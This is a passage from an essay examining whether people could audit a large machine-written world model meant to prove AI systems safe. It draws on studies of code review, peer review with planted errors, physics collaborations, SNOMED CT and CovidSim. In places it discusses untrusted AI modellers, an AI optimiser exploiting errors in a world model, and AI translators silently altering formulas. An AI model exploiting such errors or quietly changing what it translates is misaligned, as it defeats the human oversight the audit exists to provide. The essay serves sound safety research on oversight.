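The designers argue that the network would become more truthful over time. Contributors can add to it but can't delete anything, so bad models add noise without destroying knowledge, and users can later give those models less weight. As the network improves, bad contributions become easier to recognise and good ones more worthwhile to make. The designers compare this to open-source software and call the argument heuristic. The same process could also work in reverse, because poor early models wouldn't help anyone recognise bad contributions, and few people would want to join.

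In 2023, the designers built a prototype that modelled plots of land using satellite data and records from conservation projects. They say users liked it so much that they kept asking for a finished product. But they had not fully built the payments or the method for deciding whom to trust, so the prototype did not test the incentives that would lead people to correct errors.

### Did three people review every line of Google's code?

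davidad's claim that at least three people had reviewed every line of Google's code goes well beyond the published evidence. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed about 9 million changes that developers at Google made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median number of reviewers was one. Fewer than a quarter of the changes had more than one, and even very large changes had fewer than two on average.

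The study counted anyone who approved a change as a reviewer and left out changes with no reviewer. Including those would lower the figures. About 5% of changes also had comments from somebody who did not approve them. Counting these commenters as reviewers would raise the figures a little, but not close to three.

The number three may come from Google's rules. Google's own account of the process lists three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and somebody with the right training checks that it follows the programming language's style. Usually one person gives all three. An engineer who is an owner and has the style training can give the last two approvals for their own code, and then needs only one other engineer to give the first.

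Even so, Google is good evidence that people can organise review on this scale. Sadowski and colleagues report that more than 25,000 developers were making about 20,000 changes each working day. The developers whose time they tracked spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review. If that average held for all 25,000, they would spend 80,000 hours a week on review. Reading a world model of 10 million lines once would take 50,000 hours. If 1% of that model changed every day, reading the changes would take 3,500 hours a week, less than a twentieth of Google's estimated review time.

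Kolly and Segerie expect the modellers to go through about 2 million scientific papers. If every paper led to one patch, Google's developers could process the patches in 100 working days.

They could do so only if their reviews stayed as light as they are now. The median change affected 24 lines, and review usually took less than four hours, including waiting time. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections, and reviewers approved most changes without further comment. Google's reviewers also share a profession, so a change can go to any of several colleagues. In some fields that a world model covers, perhaps only a few dozen people could judge a patch.

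### What reviewers look for

The early employee who introduced code review at Google said it was mainly a way to force developers to write code that others could understand. In *Critique*, Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs still describe the main goal as making the code easier to read and maintain. When Sadowski, Söderberg and their colleagues surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, all 44 said that code review was valuable in general, but only two said the comments on that change had found a bug. Many of these changes may not have contained a bug.

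*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44% of the 873 programmers surveyed and 44% of the 165 managers. But of 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen review discussions, only 78 (14%) were about defects. More than twice as many suggested improvements, such as making code clearer or removing unused parts.

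Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten case. Five comments concerned security and six concerned high-level problems. The heat missing from the battery model in Section 1 is a high-level problem, because every line in that model is correct. If reviewers of a world model behaved like these programmers, about one comment in a hundred would be the kind that could reveal the missing heat.

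These figures can't give us the detection rate, the share of defects that reviewers find, because they don't include the defects reviewers missed. But Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest that reviewers miss a lot. Some developers complained that colleagues looked for easy errors, and one had often seen reviewers comment on formatting while overlooking problems with security or with how the program organised its data.

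The main obstacle to review was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback. Respondents described this feedback as deeper and more likely to reveal subtle defects, and said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review.

This supports davidad's wish for patches that an expert can fully understand, but it also suggests that the size of a patch is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. One programmer explained that judging a small change to unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change itself. Similarly, if a patch altered one number in the demand module of a power grid model, the reviewer would have to find out which other modules relied on that number.

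### Does more review lead to fewer defects?

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications; VTK, which produces three-dimensional graphics; and ITK, which analyses images. For each directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release. They then checked whether these counts were related to review coverage (the share of changes that somebody had reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part).

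| Release | Lines of code | Changes with a review | Directories with later defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 5.6 million | 98% | 19% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 5.2 million | 96% | 14% |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1.9 million | 39% | 9% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 1.1 million | 98% | 11% |

The project with the least review had the smallest share of directories with known defects. But the projects differ in size, in difficulty and probably in how many users report problems, so this doesn't show that review does harm. To make a fairer comparison, McIntosh and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each release. Each model predicted a directory's defects from its review coverage and participation, adjusting for factors such as its size, complexity and how much it had recently changed.

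Lower review coverage was associated with more defects in all four releases, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two. In the models' estimates, low coverage added as many as two defects to a directory, and low participation added as many as five. High coverage may therefore mean little if developers approve changes without discussing them.

Reviewers' expertise also seems to matter. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* covers six releases of Qt and OpenStack, a system for running data centres. It found that parts of the code were more likely to have defects after release if a larger proportion of their reviewers lacked expertise in that code. *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, in which McIntosh and his colleagues extended earlier work, also found a significant link between reviewers' expertise and later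 defects.

All of this evidence is observational. A team in a hurry may write worse code and also discuss it less, in which case more discussion alone would not fix the code. Still, the results give anyone auditing a world model reason not to rely on coverage alone, even though it is easy to measure and looks reassuring in a report. Qt 5.0.0 had 98% coverage, and nearly a fifth of its directories still needed repairs within six months.

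### Are all bugs shallow with enough eyes?

Anyone can read open-source software, so shared review should work best there. In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

There is a simple calculation in its favour. If each reader independently has a probability *d* of noticing a flaw, the probability that at least one of *n* readers notices it is

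1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* at only 10%, 44 readers together have a 99% chance of finding the flaw. This holds only if they all read the code and their chances are independent. If noticing the flaw requires knowing how battery cells age, and none of the 44 knows this, they will all miss it.

Raymond's longer version of the law refers to a large group of testers and fellow developers. One person runs into a problem while using the software, and another recognises the cause. This plausibly explains how projects fix bugs that cause trouble, but many security flaws cause none until somebody exploits them.

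Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind in OpenSSL, software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so if it was too long, the reply included whatever came next in the computer's memory, which might be a password. A second developer had reviewed the code before it was added. The flaw reached users in March 2012, and the public learned of it in April 2014, after two teams had found it independently. Ordinary use did not reveal it, because normal requests state the right length. Huge numbers of people relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful maintained it.

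Linux has thousands of contributors, but its security flaws can still go unfixed for years. In 2016, the kernel developer Kees Cook looked at several hundred of these flaws and found that they had been in the code for about five years on average before somebody fixed them. The true average may well be longer, because he could include only flaws that people had found.

AI systems have since found much older flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. By Anthropic's account, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

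All these flaws were apparently honest mistakes, but people have also planted flaws deliberately. In 2024, an engineer investigating why logins had become about half a second slower discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. Reviewers who assume good faith may not look for planted flaws. People reviewing a machine-written world model can't make that assumption, because one reason for demanding proofs is that nobody knows whether the AI systems are trustworthy.

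### What happens to review when machines write the changes?

Most of this evidence comes from a time when people wrote the code, which limited how much there was to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company as AI took over most of the coding. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling finished changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

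He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools. To separate the tools' effect from other changes at the company, they also compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. Without these adjustments, output per active developer had roughly doubled.

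The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company's reviews changed as follows:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
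| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end of 2025, the company was making 310 changes for every 100 it had made early in the year. Given these percentages, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

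The consequences for quality are less clear. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers did the job well enough, the human reviewers had not been catching much, or the damage had not yet appeared. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

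The study covers a single company, which gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools. Its review figures compare the company only with its own past, so other causes may have contributed to the differences. Nobody at the company had promised that people would understand every code change. A world-model project could require human review and accept patches only as fast as its experts could read them.

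But requiring somebody to approve every patch would not be enough. Human reviewers already approved about half of this company's changes without commenting. Some of those approvals are reasonable, since a good change may need no comment, but a record of approvals can't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully or just clicked a button.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have responded differently to machine-written contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, did the same in 2025. Linux kernel developers accept code written with AI if a human contributor reviews it and takes responsibility for it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones. A few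 months earlier, though, he had welcomed a long list of genuine faults that a researcher had found with AI tools.

Stenberg's experience suggests that the problem is how easily people can now produce something that takes an expert hours to assess. Projects have long had ways of dealing with contributors they don't yet trust. The *code reviews* rules for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, require two established developers to approve an outsider's change, but only one to approve a change by another established developer. A world-model project could treat every AI modeller as an outsider, but that would take twice as much of its experts' time.

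### What if nobody runs into the error?

When a change to a program causes crashes, users complain and developers can reverse it the same day. In describing its process, Google says that review doesn't have to be perfect, because it is only one of several defences. The reliability that davidad admired therefore depends a lot on testing and quick repairs as well as review.

Some parts of a world model would get similar treatment. Grid operators would soon notice if a module that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand got worse, because each day's demand would test its prediction. But the safety proof also depends on the model's predictions about events that hardly ever happen. An error that matters only in an event that occurs once in 50 years on average has a 1% chance of being exposed by that event within six months. A study like that of McIntosh and colleagues, which counted the defects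 fixed in six months, would almost certainly miss the error.

Reviewers learn less in these conditions too. In the lockdown example from the last section, whoever approved the demand module's 4% limit on forecast errors could have cited ten years of accurate forecasts. That record would have given no one a reason to review the next such module differently.

Incentives like those of the Gaia Network would also struggle with rare disasters. Its designers propose to value models by a measure called free energy, which roughly rewards a model for giving high probability to what then happens. Suppose that some disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each day. One model gives the correct figure and a rival says one in 100,000. After a year without a disaster, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to that outcome is

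(0.99999 ÷ 0.999)³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.4

in favour of the rival. The chance of such a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, so the worse model will probably be ahead at the end of the first year. When the disaster comes, the correct model gains a factor of 100 in a single day, and users who have been paying for its rival will switch. In the long run the incentives work, but they may not correct the error until after the first disaster.

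Comparing errors in a world model to ordinary bugs also understates the risk, because most users aren't looking for bugs. An AI system that searches for the most profitable plan the model allows may find the places where the model is wrong, much as an attacker finds a message length that OpenSSL didn't check. Security flaws are therefore a closer comparison, and they have survived for years in some of the most widely used software.

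People can run a world model as well as read it, and can simulate far more time than they could ever observe. This would show them what the model implies, including any absurd results that its reviewers had overlooked. But a simulation can only produce events that the model can describe. The first battery model can't describe overheating, so no battery in it would overheat even if engineers simulated ten thousand years.

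## How well do scientists find errors in one another's work?

A world model consists largely of claims about the world, and judging such claims is more a scientist's job than a programmer's. When davidad wrote that a collection of people should fully understand the model, he also took existing science as his standard. Scientists check each other's claims mainly through peer review. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editors ask a few other researchers in the field to read the manuscript and report its flaws. Several medical journals have measured how many errors these reviewers catch.

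### Planted errors

Researchers test reviewers by putting errors into a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer reports. Unlike the studies of software review in the last section, this method gives a detection rate, because the researchers know which errors they inserted.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug and wrote it up with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and 203 sent back reviews. On average, these reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Fifteen of the 203 recommended publication.

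Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. Of 420 reviewers, 221 sent reports, which commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Requiring reviewers to sign their reports did not affect how many weaknesses they found, and neither did hiding the authors' names. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that reviewers would find more errors because their names would appear on davidad's record of approvals.

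In the largest of these experiments, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

| Manuscript | Reviews | Serious errors planted | Average found |
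|---|---|---|---|
| Invented migraine trial | 203 | 10 | about a third |
| Accepted paper with added weaknesses | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| First *BMJ* paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Second *BMJ* paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Third *BMJ* paper | 418 to 522 | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

These rates may somewhat understate the reviewers' ability to find errors, because someone who has found three fatal flaws has enough to reject a paper and may not list the other six. But that can't fully explain the missed errors, because the *BMJ* reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can ruin a trial. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the rest.

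Stopping early also matters more in an audit than in peer review. An editor mainly needs to know whether to publish a paper, and three serious flaws are enough to decide that. The developers of a world model would fix the three reported flaws, but the other six would remain in the model.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that untrained *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on each paper and trained ones 117, so they were not just skimming. Reviewers have also missed errors outside medicine and since the 1990s. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

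### Can training help?

The *BMJ* experiment also tested the effect of training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some worked through a package at home, and the rest got neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the next paper, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, training no longer had a clear benefit. The trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection.

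Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, came to a similar conclusion. It estimates that trained reviewers find 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers find 2.7, but the estimate rests on a single trial and Cochrane has little confidence in it. All this evidence concerns short courses. Auditors of a world model could train for months, and these trials don't show how much that would help.

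Choosing the right reviewers may help more. In 1998, Callaham studied 395 reviewers for a medical journal whose editors rated every review from 1 to 5. When 124 of them reviewed an invented manuscript, the highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as the poorly rated ones. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found, so a project that picked auditors who rarely recommend acceptance might not get good ones.

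### What machine reviewers miss

Researchers have recently run the same kind of experiment on AI systems. Two older open models found only 12.1% of 145 errors inserted into machine-learning papers, according to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). A one-sentence instruction to verify the paper raised that to 22.2%. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a system built to look for mistakes found 60% of 90 planted ones. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. Those papers had been through peer review, so reviewers had missed or let pass an average of more than four mistakes per paper, though most were minor.

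For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. This 71% can't be compared directly with the *BMJ* reviewers' 30%, because the papers and errors were different. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. An auditor using it would have to go through about 50 comments per paper.

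The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported everything the researchers had measured. Without that statement, the researchers might have measured many things and reported only those that came out well, but no system flagged this possibility. Schroter and colleagues warned that human reviewers are especially likely to miss errors in the context of a study, which also require looking beyond the text. The missing heat in the first battery model is a similar omission, and neither human reviewers nor automated systems look dependable at finding these.

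### More papers for the same reviewers

Peer review was already imperfect when people wrote all the papers. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML, a major machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and their writing has got worse, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) reports that the chairs of CHI, a conference on how people use computers, complained of a "collapse in reviewer recruitment". Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet reviewed, has decided to cap how many each person may submit.

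Many reviewers use AI. ICML 2026 banned some of its reviewers from using language models at all, but in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents admitted using one anyway. The organisers had hidden watermarks in the manuscripts to detect violations, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that they rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, after flagging reviews that broke the ban.

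A world-model project would have a similar problem with its records. The log might show that a battery engineer read a patch when a chatbot read it instead. The content of the reviews may also change. At *Organization Science*, reviews written with AI dealt more with theory and less with data. Such reviews may miss even mechanical errors. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) mentions more than 50 accepted papers at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, that cited nonexistent works.

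The project would have some advantages over a journal, which relies mostly on volunteers. It could pay its auditors and check their work with planted errors.

### Understanding something that nobody understands whole

Science produces a lot of reliable knowledge even though each reviewer misses most of the errors in a paper. This is partly because later work retests important claims, and partly because scientists know a good deal about whom to believe. Knowing whom to believe lets the people in davidad's "collection of humans" rely on one another's checks, instead of each knowing only the part they read.

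In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked who knows the result of a physics experiment with 99 authors. The physicists split into five groups to examine 2.5 million pictures of particle collisions, and measured 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Some had built equipment and others understood the statistics, but no single author had all the evidence or the skill to judge all of it.

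Suppose a battery engineer has good reasons to believe that cells become dangerous above 60 °C. A grid planner doesn't know those reasons and couldn't assess them, but has good reasons to believe that the engineer has them. Hardwig argues that the planner then has good reasons to believe the claim too. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself," because the planner would probably do worse by trying to work it out alone.

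In the physics experiment, everyone is in the planner's position for most of the work. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no member does. He thought the second might be easier to accept, because it keeps the old principle that whoever knows something has the evidence for it.

This suggests a reasonable interpretation of davidad's phrase. A group understands a world model if, for every claim in it, some member could explain and defend the claim, and the members who rely on the claim have good reason to believe that someone could. This includes claims about how modules connect, such as the effect of a lockdown on electricity demand.

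Machine authorship makes this harder. In the experiment with 99 authors, each piece of the work had been done by a person who could explain it. If an AI system writes a cooling law after reading thousands of papers, there may be no such person. The planner defers to the building engineer, who defers to the battery engineer, who accepted the law because it looked sensible. davidad's proposal to discard whatever people can't understand would solve this problem only if the battery engineer admitted to not understanding the law.

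### How physicists review each other

Today's physics collaborations are much larger than Hardwig's example. ATLAS, which runs one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, has about 3,000 authors. A small team carries out each analysis and describes it in a detailed internal note. A few members from outside the team then question the team about the analysis and read the draft paper. After that, anyone in the collaboration can comment on the draft before a journal's reviewers see it.

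ATLAS physicists also often use blind analysis, settling their method before they look at the data that contain the answer. Otherwise they might be tempted to stop looking for mistakes once the result looks right. A second collaboration, CMS, has its own detector and software. In July 2012 both collaborations announced that they had found a new particle of about the same mass, the Higgs boson. Their agreement gave people who understood neither detector a good reason to believe them.

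The collaborations that look for gravitational waves have tested themselves with a fake signal. In September 2010, a few people secretly added it to the data from the detectors. Hundreds of scientists, who knew that this might happen, spent months analysing the signal and wrote a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011, they learned that it was fake. The exercise showed that the collaborations could recognise and measure a signal. It was less of a test of whether their members could find an error, but a world-model project could easily adapt it by planting a false claim in the model and seeing whether anyone objects.

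Even good internal review can miss errors. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN in Switzerland to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Its members had spent months looking for a mistake, and some refused to put their names to the paper. Early in 2012, the collaboration found a fibre-optic cable that was not properly plugged in. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the analysis, because the analysis was based on the times that the equipment had recorded.

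### When is it reasonable to trust an expert?

In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig wrote that others can safely rely on an expert only if the expert is honest, competent and careful, and knows where their competence ends. An engineer who is excellent on new batteries but doesn't realise how much old ones differ can be honest, competent and careful and still be a bad person to defer to about old ones.

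Outsiders have to judge this without knowing the subject. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that they look at experts' track records, their interests and biases, their qualifications, how they deal with objections and whether other experts agree with them. He pointed out that agreement can be worth nothing. If *A* has approved a claim and *B* then approves it as well, the odds that it is true change by the factor

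*P*(*B* approves | true, *A* approved) ÷ *P*(*B* approves | false, *A* approved)

Suppose that two engineers, *A* and *B*, are each nine times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. If they judge independently, their approvals turn even odds into 81 to 1. If *B* approves whatever *A* approves, whether it is true or false, *B*'s approval adds no evidence and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even with a hundred more engineers like *B*. davidad's plan to record who defers to whom is therefore very useful, as long as people are honest about it.

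In 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to Covid patients. The study reportedly used the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, and it linked the drug to more deaths. All the data came from Surgisphere, a small company run by one of the four authors. The other three authors had not seen the raw records, and the reviewers trusted the authors. Outsiders noticed that the study reported more Covid deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had officially recorded by then. Surgisphere refused to hand over its data for an independent check, and the other three authors retracted the paper two weeks after it came out.

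The many people who seemed to be behind the claim were each relying on the next, and the only one who claimed to have the evidence would not show it. A number from a source the company did not control exposed the problem. Track records, the first item on Goldman's list, also help little with claims about rare events.

### SNOMED CT

One large formal description of part of the world already exists, and people have been auditing it for years. SNOMED CT is a medical terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses, procedures and much else. It has more than 350,000 concepts. Many have definitions in description logic, a language with exact meaning that computers can reason about quickly. In simplified form, one of them might be

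Appendicitis ≡ Disorder ⊓ ∃site.Appendix ⊓ ∃change.Inflammation

which means that appendicitis is any disorder that is located in the appendix and involves inflammation. If the terminology also records that the appendix is part of the intestine, a program can work out that appendicitis is a disorder of the intestine. Nobody has to enter that by hand.

Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the Foot out of the Pelvis*, describe how SNOMED CT came to classify some injuries of the foot as disorders of the pelvis. The reasoning was valid but started from incorrect anatomy. A clinician would see the mistake immediately if shown it.

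The difficulty is choosing which concepts to show an auditor. At ten minutes per concept, reading all of SNOMED CT would take more than 58,000 hours, slightly longer than one reading of the illustrative world model of 10 million lines. Yehoshua Perl, James Geller and their colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology developed a way to choose. A program groups concepts into areas, so that all concepts whose definitions use the same set of properties, such as "site" and "change", are in one area. It then divides each area into families, each headed by a general concept. The areas and families form a map of the terminology that is small enough for an auditor to look through.

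Auditors then concentrate on the unusual parts of the map, such as very small families and concepts that belong to several families. If 200 concepts have definitions of one form and two similar concepts have another, those two may be special cases, but it is also quite likely that somebody defined them wrongly.

Christopher Ochs and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Quality Assurance for Large SNOMED CT Hierarchies*, tested this on concepts related to bleeding. Three experts reviewed 300 of them and agreed that 87 (29%) had errors. The concepts that the map had singled out had errors significantly more often than those in a control sample. Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Non-Lattice Subgraphs*, looked instead for pairs of concepts whose closest shared ancestor was ambiguous and whose names suggested a missing link. Experts examined 59 of these places in detail and found errors in every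 one, but there was no control sample.

A map like this could help auditors find omissions, which are hard for reviewers of single papers to spot. Suppose a world model describes 500 electrical devices, and 497 of the definitions have a variable for temperature. The home battery would stand out as one of the three that don't, and an auditor would ask why. This works only if most of the modellers remembered to include temperature, because the battery would look normal if they had all forgotten it.

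Reading only the suspicious places would also miss most of the errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the map marks 100 of 1,000 concepts as suspicious, and that 40% of these are wrong, compared with 20% of the rest. Each concept the auditors read would be twice as likely to be wrong as one they skipped, but 180 of the 220 errors would be in the concepts they skipped.

Hospitals can tolerate the errors in SNOMED CT because many are missing links between concepts, which might make a search of patient records incomplete but seldom hurt anyone directly. The same error rate would be much more worrying in definitions used to prove an AI system safe, because the search for a proof could exploit any error that made the system look safe. SNOMED CT is also easier to audit than a world model in one important way, because it defines what things are but includes hardly anything about how they change.

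### CovidSim

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, had an unusually public audit. It simulates how a disease spreads between people in homes, schools and workplaces. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues used it to estimate that Covid could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. The estimate influenced the British government's decision to impose a lockdown. Ferguson said he had written the code, thousands of lines of undocumented C, more than 13 years earlier to study influenza.

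The team released the program in April, after software engineers helped tidy it. Outside programmers criticized it harshly, complaining that it had few tests and could give different results from the same starting settings. The model uses random numbers by design, but such programs normally generate them from a starting value called a seed, so that the same seed gives the same run. A team at the University of Edinburgh reported a case where it did not. The developers knew of small inconsistencies like this and had considered them acceptable because they averaged results over several runs.

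That defence is reasonable for the averages, but less reassuring for an audit. A tester who changes one line and gets a different answer can't tell whether the change or the inconsistency caused it.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, then tried to reproduce the March report for CODECHECK, a project in which researchers rerun the code behind a paper and certify the output. Using the tidied program, he got numbers that were close to the report's, though not identical, and showed the same trends. The critics had been right about much of the code, but its faults had made little difference to the report's conclusions.

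It was still unclear whether those conclusions described the real epidemic. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) varied the model's inputs and measured how its predictions changed. They found that the output was most sensitive to only 19 of the model's 940 parameters, so an auditor can give those the most attention. The model could amplify uncertainty about these 19 by up to 300%. They also found that the model matched later data poorly, and that uncertainty about its parameters did not fully explain the mismatch.

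Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of School Closures on Mortality from Coronavirus Disease 2019*, judged CovidSim more favourably. They found that it would have forecast the first wave well if its users had set the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, at about 3.5. The March report mainly used 2.4 and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. At 2.4, one case leads to about 33 new infections in the fourth round of transmission, and at 3.5 it leads to 150. A guarantee that held for every value from 2.0 to 2.6 would have covered only epidemics slower than the one Britain had.

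### Plausible, correctly recorded or true

The value of 2.4 came from early data on the outbreak in Wuhan. An epidemiologist who read it in the program in March 2020 would have found it plausible, and a careful assistant who checked it against the source would have found that the team had recorded it correctly. But it was probably too low for Britain, and neither could have learned that from the text.

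Peer reviewers mostly judge plausibility. They compare a paper with what they already know, which is why they accepted Surgisphere's data. Plausibility is still worth checking. It led most physicists to disbelieve OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos long before anybody traced the result to a loose cable, although the paper had correctly reported what the instruments measured. But a plausibility check is weakest where a model goes beyond what experts already know, and it will sometimes count against a surprising but correct claim.

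Checking the record means comparing a claim with its source, or rerunning a program as Eglen did. People often neglect this because it is dull. EdexLive ran a wire story on the *Organization Science* study under the headline *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%*. The headline is plausible but wrong, since the researchers quoted in the same story say that it was submissions that rose by 42%. Machines are well suited to this work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared twelve AI reviewers, and the one that had to fetch the cited papers caught far more citation errors in astrophysics than any of the others.

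To find out whether a claim is true, somebody usually has to look beyond the documents. An auditor checking the cooling rates of home batteries could read every survey on file and confirm that the model's figures match them, but would still have to take temperature readings in some of the cupboards where the batteries are kept.

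## Can AI assistants help with the audit without having to be trusted?

An AI system could suggest which cupboards an auditor should visit, though it can't measure a cupboard's temperature by reading about it. The auditor needs very little trust to use such a suggestion, because a bad one only wastes an afternoon. If the AI system instead reports that it has checked every cooling rate and found nothing wrong, the auditor must either believe the report or do the work again.

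davidad hoped that AI assistants would help people cope with a very long formal text, but he warned that "we need to be very careful here". How careful depends on what the assistant does and on what people have to judge for themselves afterwards.

### Translating formulas into English and back

The most obvious job for an assistant is to explain each formula to a battery engineer in English and turn the engineer's corrections back into formulas. People read formal text badly, so this would help a great deal if the translations were faithful.

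Researchers have mostly tested AI on translating mathematics problems into formal language. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) describes a model trained to do this, which on its first attempt produced a statement provably equivalent to the reference version for 40.5% of the problems in one collection and 26.7% in another. The test is strict, because a correct translation fails if the checking program can't prove the equivalence, and newer models probably do better. *ReForm* (2025) reports that up to 38.5% of formal statements written by human experts also had errors of meaning.

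One way to check a formula is to have a second AI system translate it back into English and compare the result with the original English. *FormalMATH* (2025) used this method to filter thousands of machine-written statements, but still had human experts read those that passed.

The rule about hot batteries from Section 2 shows what this check can miss. Writing **G** for "always" and **X** for "at the next step", the modeller should have written the second of these formulas but wrote the first:

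hot → **X** off  and  **G**(hot → **X** off)

Suppose an assistant explains the first formula as "whenever the cells are hot, the power goes off at the next step". A second assistant would translate that sentence into the second formula, and a program would report that the two formulas differ. But if the first assistant wrote the more literal "if the cells are hot, the power is off at the next step", the second assistant could translate it back into the original formula. The check would then succeed, even though the engineer would still read an "always" into the sentence.

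Translators may also correct mistakes without mentioning them. When Bastounis and his co-authors gave a chatbot a proof with a wrong factorisation, it wrote the correct factorisation in Lean. An assistant that did this when translating the model into English would give the engineer a sensible cooling law even though the law in the model was wrong.

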